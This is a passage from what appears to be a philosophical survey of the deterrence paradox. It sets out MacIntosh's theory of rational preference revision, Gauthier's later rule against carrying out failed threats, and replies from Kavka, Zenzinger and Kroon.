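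This is a good reply to the charge of irrationality, if rationality depends only on one's preferences at the time. But the old preferences favour only the change, and still count against retaliating. Kavka can therefore say that corrupting oneself was the rational thing to do, which is what he found paradoxical. Lewis thought self-corruption was the simpler case to judge, because the same person is good at first and evil afterwards. MacIntosh also judges the agent separately at each time, but he thinks they are rational at both. (Whether they are moral is a further question.)

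An agent might also care most about not changing their own character. MacIntosh says such an agent should not change. But they do not face the deterrence dilemma, because forming the intention to retaliate would not best serve what they most want.

As a referee for the 1992 paper, Kavka raised a more general worry. If each preference is justified only because it serves an earlier one, why should it matter whether any of them is satisfied? MacIntosh replies that having an intrinsic preference for something is the same as its mattering to you. You may have been born with your first preferences and have no justification for them, but you can still assess them rationally by asking whether having different preferences would serve them better.

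A related objection is that people are their preferences, so the agent who wanted minimal harm would not survive the change. MacIntosh imagines Christ having to acquire Dr Strangelove's values to deter an evil empire. If someone wiped Christ's brain and conditioned Strangelove's values into it, Christ would be gone. But if Christ's values changed because he saw that changing them would serve the values he already had, he would still be the same person, just as people survive changing their beliefs in response to evidence.

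### Satisfying a preference by losing it

One can satisfy a preference by giving it up, odd as that may seem. The starkest case is what MacIntosh calls the Gift Dilemma. Someone will give you a thing you badly want, but only if you come to want very badly not to have it. If you change your preference, you will get the thing and be unhappy about it.

MacIntosh thinks you should change your preference. A preference is satisfied when the thing you prefer comes about, even if you no longer want it, but you get what he calls utility only if you still want it then. Rational agents try to satisfy the preferences they have now and need not aim to enjoy the result. For example, people make wills so that their families will inherit their money, although they know they won't be there to enjoy their families' security. If you want both to own something and to enjoy owning it, changing your preference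 would defeat part of your aim, and you shouldn't do it.

Wills show that it can be rational to aim at something that will happen only when you no longer want anything, but not that it is rational to arrange your own disappointment. In 1993 MacIntosh defended that second claim too, using a second marble case in which you get five marbles only if you come to hate marbles. He says you should accept, because rationality doesn't require you to serve preferences you don't yet have. Similarly, someone who wants to spend all their money on films, and foresees wishing at fifty that they had saved for a house, need not save unless they already care about that future wish. If they had to treat both preferences as present ones, they would have to prefer the films to the house and the house to the films at the same time.

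This view of prudence is hard to accept, but MacIntosh's solution to the deterrence dilemma doesn't depend on it. If the threat works, the agent gets peace, which they wanted both before and after their preferences changed. If it fails, they can still do what they then most want.

### Direct and arranged change

Kavka thought that even an ideally rational agent could change their preferences only by arranging to have something done to them. MacIntosh thinks the change could be direct, like a change of belief. If you see good evidence that it is raining, you come to believe it without deciding to or using a technique. Your beliefs about whether you need an umbrella change as well, so the connections between preferences are no obstacle to changing them. He suggests that teenagers go through something similar when they want acceptance and learn that they will get it only by ceasing to care about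 approval.

This analogy has a gap. Evidence of rain is a reason to think it is raining, but the usefulness of preferring retaliation seems to be a reason only to want that preference. MacIntosh, who credits the philosopher Howard Sobel with raising the issue, replies that in paradoxical cases an argument for preferring to prefer something is also an argument for preferring it. That comes close to assuming his conclusion. As a fallback, he says that an agent who can't change the preference directly can do so through conditioning and include the disadvantages of conditioning in the calculation.

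MacIntosh (2013), in *Assuring, Threatening, a Fully Maximizing Theory of Practical Rationality*, argues for changing one's preferences directly. He begins with an irremovable exoskeleton that will force your finger onto the retaliation button if you are attacked. Putting it on is a form of precommitment, so doing so can be rational even though the retaliation that follows is not your action. Now suppose the only available device is a pill that changes your desires. Taking it is rational for the same reason, but the retaliation then comes from your own desires, so it is your action and is rational by those desires.

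Finally, he imagines people who don't need the pill, because their desires change automatically whenever a change would serve the desires they already have. They always act on their present desires, and they can make threats that other people can't. He finds nothing irrational about them, and says it would be irrational for them to give up this ability. He concludes that a fully rational agent would be like them.

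The step to the pill is convincing if rational action depends only on one's desires at the time. The last step is weaker. People who could fall asleep whenever it suited their aims would do better than insomniacs, but insomnia isn't irrational. MacIntosh expects the objection that when a change of desires would be useful, keeping the old ones is unfortunate but not irrational. He answers that the change is rationally required and so needs no outside help. But he also holds that a direct change is not an action, and the usual rule is only that actions should maximize. He therefore needs the further principle that we should also judge desires by the effects of having them. Someone who rejects that principle can accept the argument about the pill without accepting the last step. Elijah Millgram argues against such changes in *Practical Induction* (1997), and MacIntosh says he hopes to answer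 those arguments one day.

### From useful to rational

MacIntosh accused Gauthier of arguing that retaliation must be rational because it would be useful if it were. MacIntosh's own argument can look similar, since he says that preferring retaliation is rational because preferring it is useful.

The pill involves no such mistake. Taking it is an action that maximizes the agent's expected utility, and retaliating later does too, because the agent's preferences have changed by then. Gauthier could not explain retaliation this way, because his agent still wanted to minimize harm.

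With direct change, MacIntosh does infer that an attitude is rational from the fact that it is useful. He had rejected a similar inference about beliefs, which can be useful but false. His best defence is that preferences are neither true nor false, so a useful preference cannot be mistaken. That defence depends on the subjective view of value, which he favours.

MacIntosh comes much closer to Gauthier when he considers objective value, as he notes himself. He tentatively suggests that if preferring retaliation is objectively preferable, and one can rightly prefer only what is truly preferable, then retaliation must be preferable too. This has the same form as Gauthier's argument that retaliation must be rational because it is rational to intend it. A critic can also reverse it in the same way, by arguing that retaliation is not preferable, so nobody can rightly prefer it.

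### The Prisoner's Dilemma and Zenzinger's critique

MacIntosh (1991), in *Preference's Progress*, applies the same solution to the Prisoner's Dilemma. In that problem, each of two people does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. He argues that each should come to prefer cooperating with people who have suitable preferences.

Each person must do more than prefer the outcome in which both cooperate. Suppose you value that outcome at 40, defecting against a cooperator at 30, mutual defection at 20, and cooperating with a defector at 10. If you choose in secret and the other person is equally likely to cooperate or defect, cooperating is worth 0.5 × 40 + 0.5 × 10 = 25, and defecting is worth 0.5 × 30 + 0.5 × 20 = 25, so you have no reason to choose one over the other. You must therefore also come to value the act of cooperating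 with such people, much as the retaliator must value retaliation for its own sake.

Zenzinger criticizes an earlier version of this proposal in *The Resurgence of the Foole*, published in *Auslegung*. The Foole is the character in Hobbes's *Leviathan* who asks why anyone should keep an agreement when they would benefit from breaking it. Zenzinger finds the approach promising but thinks it doesn't answer the Foole, because people who are free to change their preferences once are free to change them again. Someone who has to cooperate first can't be sure that the other person will still want to cooperate afterwards, and so will prudently defect. The equivalent in deterrence is an enemy who doubts that the agent will still want to retaliate after an attack.

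MacIntosh can answer that rational agents change their preferences only when the change serves the preferences they already have. Someone who now wants to cooperate has no reason to stop wanting it once the other has cooperated. Zenzinger anticipates a reply based on the odds of such a change, and objects that a prudent person might still act to avoid the worst outcome. That fear is reasonable for real people, who are not perfectly rational, but it matters less for deterrence, because an enemy may hold back even if it thinks retaliation is likely but not certain.

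The philosopher Peter Danielson worried that each side might keep changing its preferences to extract more from the other. MacIntosh replies that in the Prisoner's Dilemma both sides have an interest in coordinating their preferences. Hostile powers may have no such interest. An enemy could gain by becoming indifferent to threats, like the threat-ignorer on Parfit's desert island, and the agent's change of preference would then not deter it.

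Zenzinger also objects that morality involves constraint, and that people who cooperate because they want to are not constraining themselves. MacIntosh replies that they are still acting against the interests they started with. Unlike Hobbes's citizens, who keep agreements because they fear a penalty, they have come to care about cooperating for its own sake. Doing what you want is selfish only if what you want is selfish. This is a good defence of wanting to cooperate, but it does little to defend wanting to retaliate, because retaliation helps nobody once deterrence has failed.

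## Gauthier's rejection of threats and MacIntosh's later reply

By 1994 Gauthier had come to think it irrational to carry out a nuclear threat that had failed to deter. In *Assure and Threaten* he still holds that a rational person keeps some commitments even when breaking them would be advantageous, but he now wants a rule that covers cooperation but not retaliation.

His main example comes from Hume. Your crops will be ready next week and your neighbour's in a fortnight, and you would both do better harvesting together than alone. But you are about to retire to Florida, you don't care about your neighbour, and your local reputation will soon be worthless to you. Once your neighbour has helped you, helping in return would take effort and gain you nothing. Your neighbour knows this, so he will help only in return for a sincere assurance.

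Under Gauthier's new rule, when the time comes to act on a commitment, you keep it if you expect your life to go at least as well by doing so as you would have expected it to go had you made no commitment. Otherwise, you do whatever is best from then on. Because nobody can rationally intend what they expect to be irrational, you can make only commitments that you expect to pass this test. You can commit to helping your neighbour harvest in return for his help, since keeping that commitment leaves you better off than harvesting alone.

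The comparison is with making no commitment, not with making the best one. Suppose you offer $100 for something its owner would have sold for $50. You should still pay the $100 if the thing is worth that much to you. Drinking the toxin in Kavka's puzzle also passes this test.

A threat fails the test. Suppose you and a neighbour share the upkeep of a lane, and the neighbour plans to stop, expecting you to carry on alone. You threaten to let the lane decay. If the neighbour stops anyway and you carry out the threat, you have no usable lane. Without the threat, you would have maintained the lane alone, which you prefer to having none. Unlike an assurance, which you have to keep because it worked, a threat has to be carried out only if it failed. In the earlier nuclear illustration, retaliating brings the total harm to 100 units. Without the threat, the expected harm was 40, and even a certain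 attack would have caused only 50.

Gauthier gave up his earlier view because when a threat fails, the person who made it learns that it wasn't their best course, though they had believed it was. He agrees that the failure doesn't show it was unreasonable to make the threat, but he thinks that someone who retaliates anyway is disregarding what they have learned.

Gauthier leaves room for some threats. A firm's policy of retaliating against competitors who cut their prices may pay overall even if one act of retaliation does not. The firm should then retaliate, because it is still better off than if it had never had the policy. He does not extend this to what he calls apocalyptic threats, which would bring utter disaster on whoever carried them out, because no policy could yield enough benefit to make up for that.

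The change looked like an improvement because it seemed to preserve Gauthier's defence of cooperation without endorsing retaliation. MacIntosh explains that some critics had treated Gauthier's approval of retaliation as a refutation of his whole approach, including that defence. Retaliating seemed monstrous, and it would also leave the retaliator far worse off by their own standards.

### MacIntosh's objections to the new rule

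Some assurances of cooperation have the structure of a threat, so the line between cooperation and deterrence is less neat than this suggests. MacIntosh imagines a Prisoner's Dilemma in which the other person chooses first, and will make their own cooperation 80 per cent likely if you commit yourself to cooperating afterwards. If mutual cooperation is worth 3 to you, mutual defection 2, and cooperating with a defector 1, the commitment has an expected value of 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 1 = 2.6, against 2 without it. But there is a 20 per cent chance that you will have to cooperate with someone who has just defected, which leaves you with 1. That is worse than if you had never committed yourself, so the rule forbids the commitment.

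Gauthier had noticed the problem himself. In his version, harvesting alone is worth 5 to you, while exchanging help has a 0.8 chance of being worth 8 and a 0.2 chance of being worth nothing. An unconditional assurance is worth 6.4 on average, but you couldn't rationally honour it in the bad case. So the only assurance you can offer is to help if things turn out well. Your neighbour refuses, because that offer is worth 8 to them on average and refusing is worth 9. Gauthier accepts this result for single commitments, though someone with a policy of making risky assurances could honour the occasional bad one. MacIntosh doesn't treat his own example as a refutation either, since rationality might rule out some useful commitments.

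MacIntosh's next objection is that the reversion problem remains. Once your neighbour has helped with your harvest, you would do best to intend to leave for Florida without helping in return. Gauthier suggested in correspondence that someone whose commitments lapse in this way does not deliberate in the most advantageous way. MacIntosh agrees, but thinks that no rule of deliberation can prevent the lapse while the agent's desires stay the same, because the rule has to serve those desires. The dispute over Gauthier's 1984 theory was about the same point.

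MacIntosh then considers what the rule costs someone who faces a likely attack. It protects them from a very unlikely disaster, in which they would have to retaliate, at the price of an almost certain one. In the nuclear illustration, they accept 40 units of expected harm when they could have had 1. On his reading, Gauthier now chooses intentions so as to avoid the worst possible outcome, where he used to maximize expected utility. (Gauthier does say in a note that he is less convinced than he was that maximizing expected utility is the only rational way to deal with risk.)

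Gauthier answers that the better bet isn't available, because nobody can rationally intend an irrational act. MacIntosh points out that this depends on which acts are irrational, and that retaliation wasn't irrational under the 1984 theory. He adds that someone who honours an assurance also knowingly gives up an advantage, and so differs from the retaliator only in degree. But people who honour assurances, unlike retaliators, can say they are still better off for having made them. MacIntosh calls the comparison "a tough call" and looks for something more decisive.

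### The inconsistency argument

He finds it in an argument that the 1994 theory contradicts itself. Set out in steps, it runs:

1. It is irrational to pass up an action when passing it up would make one's life go worse.
2. In a deterrence dilemma, there could be an action that would cause the agent to intend to retaliate, such as arranging for someone to brainwash them.
3. Passing up that action would make the agent's life go worse, because an attack would be much more likely.
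4. So the theory requires the action.
5. The theory forbids the intention to retaliate, because acting on it would leave the agent worse off than never having formed it.
6. A theory that forbids an intention also forbids any action that would produce it.
7. So the theory forbids the very action that it requires.

MacIntosh thinks the same argument defeats every theory on which rational agents have a permanent aim and must never intend to act against it. The aim might be to satisfy one's original desires, to bring about what is objectively good, or to obey universal moral laws. For each aim, he says, there is a possible situation in which the agent would best serve it by forming an intention to act against it. He concludes that the aim has to change in such situations, as it does in preference revision.

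Few people have access to a brainwasher, but MacIntosh replies that a true theory cannot contradict itself even about a merely possible action. One could also read the theory as a set of instructions, which can conflict without being false, and many philosophers accept that moral requirements sometimes conflict. He answers that conflicting instructions still leave the agent without guidance, and that philosophers usually present these theories as truths.

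The weak point is step 6, which MacIntosh asserts more than he argues for. It is plausible if the theory imposes a duty never to have the intention, since a duty not to be in some state is normally a reason not to put oneself in it. It is much less plausible if the theory only supplies a standard for assessing intentions. Believing that the earth is flat is irrational given the evidence, but if someone offers you a fortune to take a pill that will make you believe it, taking the pill may be rational, without contradiction. Lewis, who judges forming an intention and acting on it separately, could say the same about arranging to become a retaliator. Kavka also gives a reason to judge them separately. He describes a deliberately formed intention as the end of the act of forming it and the beginning of the act intended. We can assess the intention as part of either act, and in deterrence the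 two assessments conflict.

MacIntosh himself accepts something similar about the exoskeleton, since he says that only putting it on has to be rational. He can reply that a rule of rationality applies to an intention but not to the forced movement, because the movement isn't an action. This difference is real, but it doesn't show that a rule about intentions is also a rule about what causes them.

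The brainwashing example causes MacIntosh another difficulty. He describes it as giving the agent new desires that make the threat rational "even by Gauthier's standard". If so, the theory doesn't forbid the resulting intention, and step 5 no longer applies. He needs an action that produces the intention without changing the agent's desires, so that the agent intends something they still have every reason not to do. Such an action seems possible, but it is a case of making oneself irrational, which Gauthier had discussed at length.

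Gauthier imagines an objector, who he says might be Parfit, who thinks it is sometimes rational to make oneself reason badly. He grants that this position is formally consistent, but objects that it makes rational deliberation self-defeating and says that his own account avoids this. So he could deny step 6 and say that a rational agent should arrange to have the irrational intention. That would save his theory from contradiction, but in the case of apocalyptic threats it would have the same defect as the objector's. He partly admits this at the end of the paper, where he says that no account of reasons can make an agent's life go best as judged from every point in time.

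A defender of permanent aims might try to avoid the conflict by building the restriction into the aim, such as "minimize harm, but never by intending to cause it." MacIntosh replies by imagining a demon who will make you violate this aim immediately unless you form a conditional intention to violate it later. He thinks you have a duty to comply with the aim as often as possible, so the conflict returns. But people who believe in such restrictions usually deny this duty. They think one must not kill an innocent person even to prevent several other killings.

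### Kavka's three moral principles

The dilemma also causes trouble for morality. Kavka identified three principles that connect the evaluation of acts with the evaluation of people:

- The Wrongful Intentions Principle: it is wrong to intend to do what one knows to be wrong.
- The Right-Good Principle: an act is right if and only if a morally good person would do it in the same situation.
- The Virtue Preservation Principle: it is wrong deliberately to lose or reduce one's own moral virtue.

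All three principles seem obvious. For instance, a man who fully intends to murder someone, and fails only because the victim has a heart attack first, seems as bad as a murderer. But Kavka also assumes that one should do the most useful thing when it would prevent an enormous and unjust harm and carries only a small risk of doing something inherently evil. On that assumption, the deterrence dilemma counts against all three principles, because it is right to form an intention that it would be wrong to carry out, and a good and rational person could form it only by becoming worse.

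Kavka compares three people in this position. One refuses to corrupt himself and lets the disaster happen, and we suspect him of caring too much about his own purity. Another succeeds in corrupting himself, and we wonder how good he was to begin with. The third sincerely tries to corrupt himself and fails, and Kavka thinks we admire him most. Kavka is willing to make an exception to the Wrongful Intentions Principle for deterrence, but he finds the other two principles much harder to qualify, and he ends without a solution.

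MacIntosh replied in 1992 by treating the principles as preferences. He considers someone who wants harm to be minimal, and who also wants never to prefer anything at odds with that, always to act as a person averse to harm would, and never to become less like such a person. Forming the intention to retaliate would violate some of these preferences, so he says this person isn't in a deterrence dilemma. Their preferences also conflict, because minimizing harm requires a change of character that the other preferences rule out. He suggests that a rational morality must therefore rank them in a way that allows this change.

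His other suggestion is to read the principles as rules for reasoning from a morally correct starting point. A good agent is then someone who started with an aversion to harm and has reasoned correctly from it ever since. On this reading, making the threat doesn't involve a wrongful intention, and a good person would make it without becoming less virtuous.

MacIntosh's reading keeps the wording of the principles but loses most of their content. It permits the self-corruption Kavka described whenever the change was useful, and someone could kill millions to no purpose and still count as good because of where they started. The ranking is more plausible, since Kavka himself thinks that preventing a catastrophe can outweigh other moral considerations. But anyone who says that an agent should sometimes sacrifice virtue for others has accepted Kavka's paradox rather than removed it.

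### Bad faith

Someone who cares about human lives because they matter, and then comes to want retaliation because wanting it is useful, seems to betray what they know. In 1992 MacIntosh answered that this need not involve self-deception, because the agent believes throughout that retaliation causes harm and changes only their attitude to that harm. In 2013 he took up a harder version of the charge. Followers of Hume believe that something is an aim only because someone desires it, so on their view an agent whose desires have changed has nothing left to betray. But if lives are objectively valuable, they remain so after the agent stops caring about them.

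MacIntosh answers by separating the reasons why something is good from the reasons to be responsive to its goodness. Suppose that whatever makes peace good also gives us conclusive reason to stay disposed to promote it, and that the only way to promote peace is to do something that removes this disposition. We would then have to do it, for the sake of peace, and also not do it, to keep the disposition. MacIntosh concludes that the goodness of peace is not always a conclusive reason to be responsive to it. After losing the disposition, the agent can agree that retaliating would cause massive and pointless harm, but this is no longer a reason for them not to retaliate.

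MacIntosh uses a parable about childhood to make this seem less strange. Children begin as "tiny, selfish gorillas" who want food, air, love and approval. They depend on adults for everything and can't hide their motives. The adults withhold trust and treats until they see that a child has come to want fairness for its own sake. So the child's selfish aims give it a reason to acquire moral ones. MacIntosh thinks an adult in a deterrence dilemma can rationally make the same kind of change in the other direction.

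The parable is a believable account of how people might acquire moral aims, but it doesn't show that children have no reason to care about others until doing so benefits them. Parents also bribe children to learn arithmetic, but the sums were already correct. Someone who believes in objective value will say that moral education teaches children to notice reasons they already had, and that the retaliator has stopped noticing them.

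The argument about peace doesn't settle the matter, because it is the inconsistency argument in a different form. A critic can say that the agent should do what peace requires, lose the disposition, and from then on fail to respond to reasons that still apply. MacIntosh relies on the inconsistency argument even more heavily at the end of the paper. He lists other complaints about changing one's aims, including that it would be insane or show a lack of integrity, and says they must all contain mistakes because they assume that some aims are permanently required. He leaves finding the mistakes for another time.

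MacIntosh also denies that the agent simply becomes a monster. They still want to minimize harm except when carrying out a threat they had to make, and someone who did nothing to prevent the destruction of half the planet would also seem monstrous. He argues that if we condemn the agent both for keeping the old aims and for acting on the new ones, they could escape blame only by changing their aims and keeping them at once. This is a fair objection to blaming the agent for the change. It is a less convincing objection to blaming them for the retaliation, since one can praise somebody for accepting a terrible risk to their character and still be appalled by what they became. MacIntosh isn't entirely consistent about this. In the main text he speaks of rationally becoming immoral in desperate circumstances, but in a footnote he says it seems a mistake simply to call such an agent immoral.

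### Kroon's angry deterrer

Kroon discusses the charge, which bears on all of these positions, that no truly moral agent could understand what retaliation involves and still be willing to carry it out. He thinks a moral agent could, without acquiring new values. His account is also a response to Gauthier's 1994 claim that rational agents cannot intend what they believe they will have no reason to do.

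Kroon's deterrer imagines the attack happening despite everything she has done to show how much she cares about preventing it. The thought makes her angry, and while imagining it she wants revenge and chooses to retaliate. She knows that retaliating would be irrational and wrong, but also that she might really do it and that her enemy can see this. So she keeps her weapons and avoids long reviews or delays that would make them hard to use. Her threat works because even rational and decent people can lose self-control after a great enough injury.

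Unlike MacIntosh's agent, Kroon's still wants her actions to serve her original ends, and she accepts "the stupidity of retaliating". Kroon says that if deterrence fails and the agent retaliates, she will have turned out to be less than fully rational, but only through bad luck, since someone just like her whose threat succeeded would still be fully rational.

This is a better answer to the moral charge than MacIntosh's, because the agent never stops recognizing that retaliation would be wrong. But it explains only how a good person could make the threat, and doesn't justify carrying it out. It also requires anger that an enemy will believe in. Kroon concedes that such anger may be lacking when the victim is an ally, and he thinks this was always the problem with American attempts to deter a nuclear attack on Western Europe.
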